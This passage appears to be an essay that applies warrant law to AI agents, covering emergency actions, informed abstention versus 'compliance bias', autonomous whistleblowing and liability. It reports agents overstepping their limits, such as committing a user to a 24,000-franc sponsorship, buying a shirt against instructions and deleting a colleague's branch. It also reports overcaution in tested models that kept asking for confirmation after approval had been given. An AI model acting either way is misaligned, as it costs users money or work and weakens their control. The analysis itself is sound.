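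Surveillance law adds a deadline. Under the US federal wiretap statute, specially designated officials can start a tap before a judge approves it in emergencies, such as when someone is in immediate danger of death, but investigators must apply for approval within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the tap must end and the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must rule on an urgent warrant within three working days and, if the commissioner refuses approval, can order the authorities to destroy what they collected.

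An agent could similarly be allowed to act without approval only if serious harm is imminent and there is no time to ask. It could do no more than the danger requires, and someone would have to review the action afterwards. A court reviews a home entry only if someone challenges it, but the owner of a file may never learn that an agent touched it, so review of an agent's actions should be automatic, as it is for wiretaps.

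The agent also shouldn't be able to use an emergency it caused to justify acting without approval. Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012), in *Taking Warrants Seriously*, cite a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court let police rely on an emergency they had caused by knocking on a door, when they could have applied for a warrant. That is a poor model for agents. If an agent starts moving a company's databases at midnight, knowing that everyone is asleep, and the move goes wrong, it should not be able to use that failure to justify a drastic repair at two o'clock.

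### A data leak at two in the morning

Suppose an agent is doing routine maintenance on a company's storage when it finds that anyone on the internet can open a folder of customers' bank details. It messages the engineer on call and the security team, but nobody answers, and the staff don't return until eight. The agent has the technical access to change the folder's settings, but its task did not mention them.

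The agent could close the folder to outsiders, which the staff can reverse in the morning, or it could delete the files. Bar-Gill and Friedman propose that an officer in an emergency should first stabilise the situation, then seek permission for anything more. Under that rule, the agent may close the folder and save the record of who has opened it, but it should wait for an answer before deleting anything or writing to the customers.

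An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. There is a 90% chance that the folder is open by mistake and a 10% chance that the company published it on purpose, perhaps because the names in it are made up for testing. A real leak does 10 units of harm an hour, or 60 by eight o'clock. Closing a folder that should be open does its users 2 units of harm an hour, or 12 by then. Deleting the files also ends the leak, but there is a 20% chance that no other copy exists, in which case the loss is 500 units.

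| Step | Loss if the folder is open by mistake | Loss if it is open on purpose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until eight | 60 | 0 | 54 |
| Close the folder | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Delete the files | 100 | 112 | 101.2 |

Deleting the files is worse than doing nothing, even though it stops the leak. Closing the folder is better than waiting whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in six. An agent with only a weak suspicion can therefore be justified in taking a temporary step such as closing the folder, but it would not be justified in deleting the files even if it were nearly certain of the leak.

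This works only if the effects of the command can be undone as well as the command itself. If the company's payment system reads from that folder, closing it could stop wages from going out, and people could miss their rent even if the folder is reopened at eight. The agent should check what depends on the folder before closing it. It should also confirm that the leak is real, for example by trying to open the folder from outside without a password, because an attacker who wanted to shut down a service could plant a false alarm.

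Police can enter a stranger's house to help because the law gives them that power, but an agent has only the authority its principal could have given it. If the exposed folder belongs to another company, the agent should warn that company and not log in with a password it has found. Within its own company, the staff can settle most of this in advance by listing the holding steps the agent may take alone and the people it must try to reach first. They should also decide what happens if nobody responds. An unapproved wiretap has to stop, but the folder should stay closed until someone makes a decision, because reopening it automatically after 48 hours would restart the leak.

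### Stopping and naming what is missing

Most of the time there is no emergency, and an agent without approval can stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers teach agents to keep going instead. Most benchmarks score only finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly does as well as one that checked. Some graders give the same zero to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting tendency to keep going "compliance bias".

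Their alternative is "informed abstention", in which the agent withholds its next tool call and explains what is missing and how to supply it. They distinguish three kinds of gap.

| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when two employees are called Sarah | Ask which Sarah, and for what reason |
| Verification | The agent has restarted a server but can't tell whether it is running | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person |
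| Authority | The user requests a $5,000 bonus but has not given the approval it needs | State exactly what it will do and ask for approval |

They tested this on 144 simulated requests about staff records and servers. In 120, something was missing, and in the other 24, the user had explicitly approved the action. Seven models ran under three conditions: with no advice about pausing, with written advice to be careful, and with a checkpoint program that inspected each tool call before it ran. The checkpoint looked for missing details and checked the state of the server, and a separate model judged whether the user had agreed.

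In each pair below, the first figure is the share of incomplete requests that the system stopped, and the second is the share of approved requests that it carried out.

| Model | No advice | Written advice | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

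The written advice only told agents to "try to make sure the user actually wants to proceed" before sensitive operations. With it, GPT-4o carried out one of the 24 approved requests, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation from users who had already given it. With the checkpoint, it carried out 22.

The comparison makes the checkpoint look more effective than it is, though. Agents in that condition were also told not to ask again once the user had approved, and this instruction alone may account for much of the recovery. The agents without advice had been told "Do not delay", so their results probably exaggerate how readily agents proceed by default. A single approved request shifts the result by four percentage points, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The checkpoint did not block 9 to 12% of incomplete requests, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute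 these to agents that declined on their own before calling any tool, so there was nothing to block.

This caution also causes needless stops. With the checkpoint, between two and six of the 24 approved requests stalled, depending on the model. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 lack something important, and its checkpoint stops 90% of those and 25% of the rest. It then makes 18 useful stops and 245 needless ones. If a user answers within a minute, and each needless stop does 0.5 units of harm, as in the branch example, the total is about 123 units. The checkpoint is then worthwhile if an average mistake does more than 7 units of harm. Overnight, a stalled job may wait for hours. At 5 units a stop, an average mistake would have to do more than 68 units of harm to justify the checkpoint. Wrongly deleting a colleague's branch would still do well over that much harm, but sorting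 a mailbox badly would not. An agent can reduce the harm from waiting by working on other parts of the job and leaving its question for the morning.

### Reporting wrongdoing without permission

Suppose the agent that found the leak also finds emails showing that managers have known about it for months and hidden it from customers. It could tell a regulator without asking anyone. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, in effect tells them to rule this out for now.

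Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to a suitable outside body could be right in principle once a model has exhausted its other options. But it thinks Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society hasn't prepared for AI systems that report people on their own initiative. It admits that an exemplary human professional might act differently. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has opened to it.

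The main argument against this restriction is that agents are taking over work in which employees used to notice wrongdoing. If only agents read the company's emails, nobody else may be able to report what is in them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly worry that governments could use obedient "AI henchmen" to carry out orders that human officials would refuse. They propose agents that won't break the law for their principals. Refusing is much safer than reporting, because a mistaken refusal accuses nobody, but it doesn't help the customers whose details are already exposed.

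The case for the restriction is that serious wrongdoing is rare, so even an accurate agent could accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 jobs in a million involve serious wrongdoing, and an agent reports 99 of them but also wrongly reports one in every 1,000 innocent jobs. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,100 reports would accuse innocent people. An agent often sees only part of the records, so a properly approved loan to a director may look like theft. Someone could also plant false evidence. An accusation is also very hard to take back, unlike closing a folder.

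These rates are guesses, but even a much better agent would make many false accusations. Anthropic's restriction therefore seems right for reports to outsiders that rest on an agent's own inferences. It is harder to defend if companies give agents no other way to report concerns. A compliance officer, or better an independent body, could treat agents' reports as requests for review and check the records before accusing anyone. If the people hiding the leak also control that channel, the restriction leaves the customers unprotected.

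### Whether approval beforehand is the right tool

Bar-Gill and Friedman note that scholars have counted from fifteen to more than twenty exceptions to the warrant requirement, and want to keep only the emergency exception. Amar (1994), in *Fourth Amendment First Principles*, concludes from the exceptions that the requirement was never real.

Amar argues that in the founders' time, lawsuits like Wilkes's protected people because a jury heard both sides and could award heavy damages if it found a search unreasonable. But a lawful warrant gave the officer a complete defence, even though the official who issued it had heard only from the person who wanted the search. Warrants were therefore "friends of the searcher, not the searched". Amar would return the decision to juries and add modern remedies, such as suits against the government itself. Reviewing an agent's action afterwards would have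 the same advantages, since the colleague who lost a branch could take part and everyone would know what the deletion had destroyed.

William Stuntz had already identified the main weakness of later review in a 1991 article on warrants, which Bar-Gill and Friedman summarise. An officer who explains a search after making it can invent details to fit what he found, which he can't do if he has to give his reasons first. Judges are also reluctant to rule against an officer who turned out to be right. Carol Steiker, answering Amar in 1994, defended the preference for warrants as a "triumph of rules over standards". An officer can more easily tell whether he has a warrant than whether a jury will later find his search reasonable.

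*The Virtues and Vices of the Exclusionary Rule* (Stuntz, 1997) describes another drawback of damages. A commendable search can be very similar to an illegal one, and a salaried officer gains little from making one more search. If he had to pay for his mistakes, he would make fewer bad searches but also many fewer good ones. Stuntz thinks that excluding illegally obtained evidence deters better, because the officer loses only what he gained. Companies that sell agents are less likely to be deterred from acting, since they profit from the work. But a developer can still apply the idea of exclusion by giving an agent no credit, in training or in tests, for a task it completed by overstepping. This would counteract compliance bias, though it would not restore lost files.

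Bar-Gill and Friedman offer a way to choose between prior approval and later review. The law requires permission in advance for driving, putting up a building or selling a new drug because damages alone would not deter people enough. The wrongdoer may be unable to pay for the harm, the harm may be hard to value, or the standard of care may be vague. For agents, this suggests that later review is enough when money or a backup can put things right, as it could for the journalist whose agent spent $31 on eggs. It is not enough when an agent is about to publish medical records, because no payment can make them private again.

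They also argue that having to state reasons makes officers think again, even if the magistrate is inattentive. In Pittsburgh, police made far fewer searches after a court-backed agreement forced them to report each one in detail, and crime hardly changed. Police find something illegal in nearly 90% of searches under a warrant, compared with 10 to 20% of searches at traffic stops. This evidence is suggestive at best, since police tend to seek warrants when their case is already strong, and we can't tell whether the drop in Pittsburgh came from giving reasons or from being watched. The benefit may also be smaller for an agent, which can easily write a page of fluent reasons without reconsidering what it plans to do.

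Stuntz's point about timing still applies. Bar-Gill and Friedman suggest that an officer with no time to get a warrant should dictate his reasons into a recorder just before he acts. An agent can do the same in seconds, so it should record its grounds first even in an emergency. The record would also help to correct for hindsight bias, which may work differently for agents. Judges mostly see searches that found something, whereas people who investigate agents mostly see disasters and may condemn a sound decision because it ended badly.

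### When an approval moves the blame

The good-faith exception is a modern version of what Amar complained about, that a warrant protects the officer. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use drugs that police had found under a warrant a judge should not have issued. The officers had reasonably relied on the judge, and the Court saw no point in deterring police from a mistake that wasn't theirs. The same exception may keep the evidence admissible in Okello Chatrie's case. It leaves the person searched with little remedy, because the police may rely on the judge and the exclusionary rule is not meant to punish judges.

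Applying for approval can also be useful to someone who expects to be refused. Bar-Gill and Friedman mention that an officer may apply for a warrant with no chance of being granted, so that the magistrate takes the blame if the suspect later commits a crime.

A permission prompt can shift blame in the same way. When a deletion goes wrong, the company that built the agent can point out that the user clicked "approve". But a magistrate is paid to decide and doesn't suffer if the decision is wrong, while the user has other work to do and may lose the files. The company also designed the prompt and can foresee that many people will approve without reading it.

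The limits the Court set in *Leon* would be fair here. Police can't rely on a warrant if they misled the judge, if the judge abandoned a neutral role, if the affidavit was so thin that no reasonable officer would have trusted it, or if the warrant plainly failed to describe its target. An approval likewise shouldn't protect a company whose agent misstated the facts, or whose prompt asked only "Proceed with cleanup?" If the prompt named the branch and its owner, and the user approved the deletion knowing the work was a colleague's, the user bears most of the blame.

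### Who pays when an agent oversteps

AB 316, a California statute passed in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the statute keeps other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far others were at fault. The statute therefore doesn't settle how a court should divide the loss between a user and a developer.

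Yao discusses a case in which that division would be difficult. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to approach people, and sponsorship is one way to get into such an event, but the agent agreed to it without consulting him.

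Yao would resolve such cases with rules that courts already apply to people. When a user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, a court can ask who controlled the means, as it does with independent contractors. When an agent abandons the task for goals of its own, it is more like an employee who leaves his duties for a private errand, and the employer may not be liable for harm he causes on it. The developer might then be liable for a defective product. These rules would give developers a reason to make agents ask before committing their users' money.

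The user's permission doesn't always protect the developer either. In a case Baker McKenzie describes, an online marketplace sued the developer of a browsing agent that had entered customers' accounts. A court provisionally barred the agent from the accounts, rejecting the argument that the agent automatically had the same access as its user. The order is on hold during an appeal.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits. Liability is therefore weakest when the state uses agents, which makes advance approval and agents that refuse illegal orders more important in those cases.

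### Logs and the right to contest

A court deciding who was at fault in Davos would need to know what Heyneman asked for and what the agent did next. Yao treats the log of their interaction as the main evidence, but a single log may not be enough. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Its provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order, and the payment company has the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, there may be nothing that connects the charge to the task.

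The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would cover part of this. It would generally require agents acting for users under limited, revocable authority to record their actions as they happen. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. However, the bill doesn't expressly require companies to link their records. The article proposes a random reference number for each task, which every company involved would store with a signed record of the user's limits, similar to a payment mandate.

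Even a complete log doesn't help someone who can't see it or has nobody to complain to. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and counted how many clearly described each kind of safeguard.

| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
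| Where someone can stop it | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that they don't describe there. The counts therefore don't show how many agents lack these safeguards. But the gap between 37 and 1 suggests that developers have thought much more about recording actions than about answering for them.

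The gap matters most to people who never dealt with the agent. The user who asked for old branches to be deleted can read the session's log, but a colleague who lost a branch may not know that an agent was involved. She needs to receive a notice of what was deleted, who authorised it and who can reverse it, while the backup still exists.
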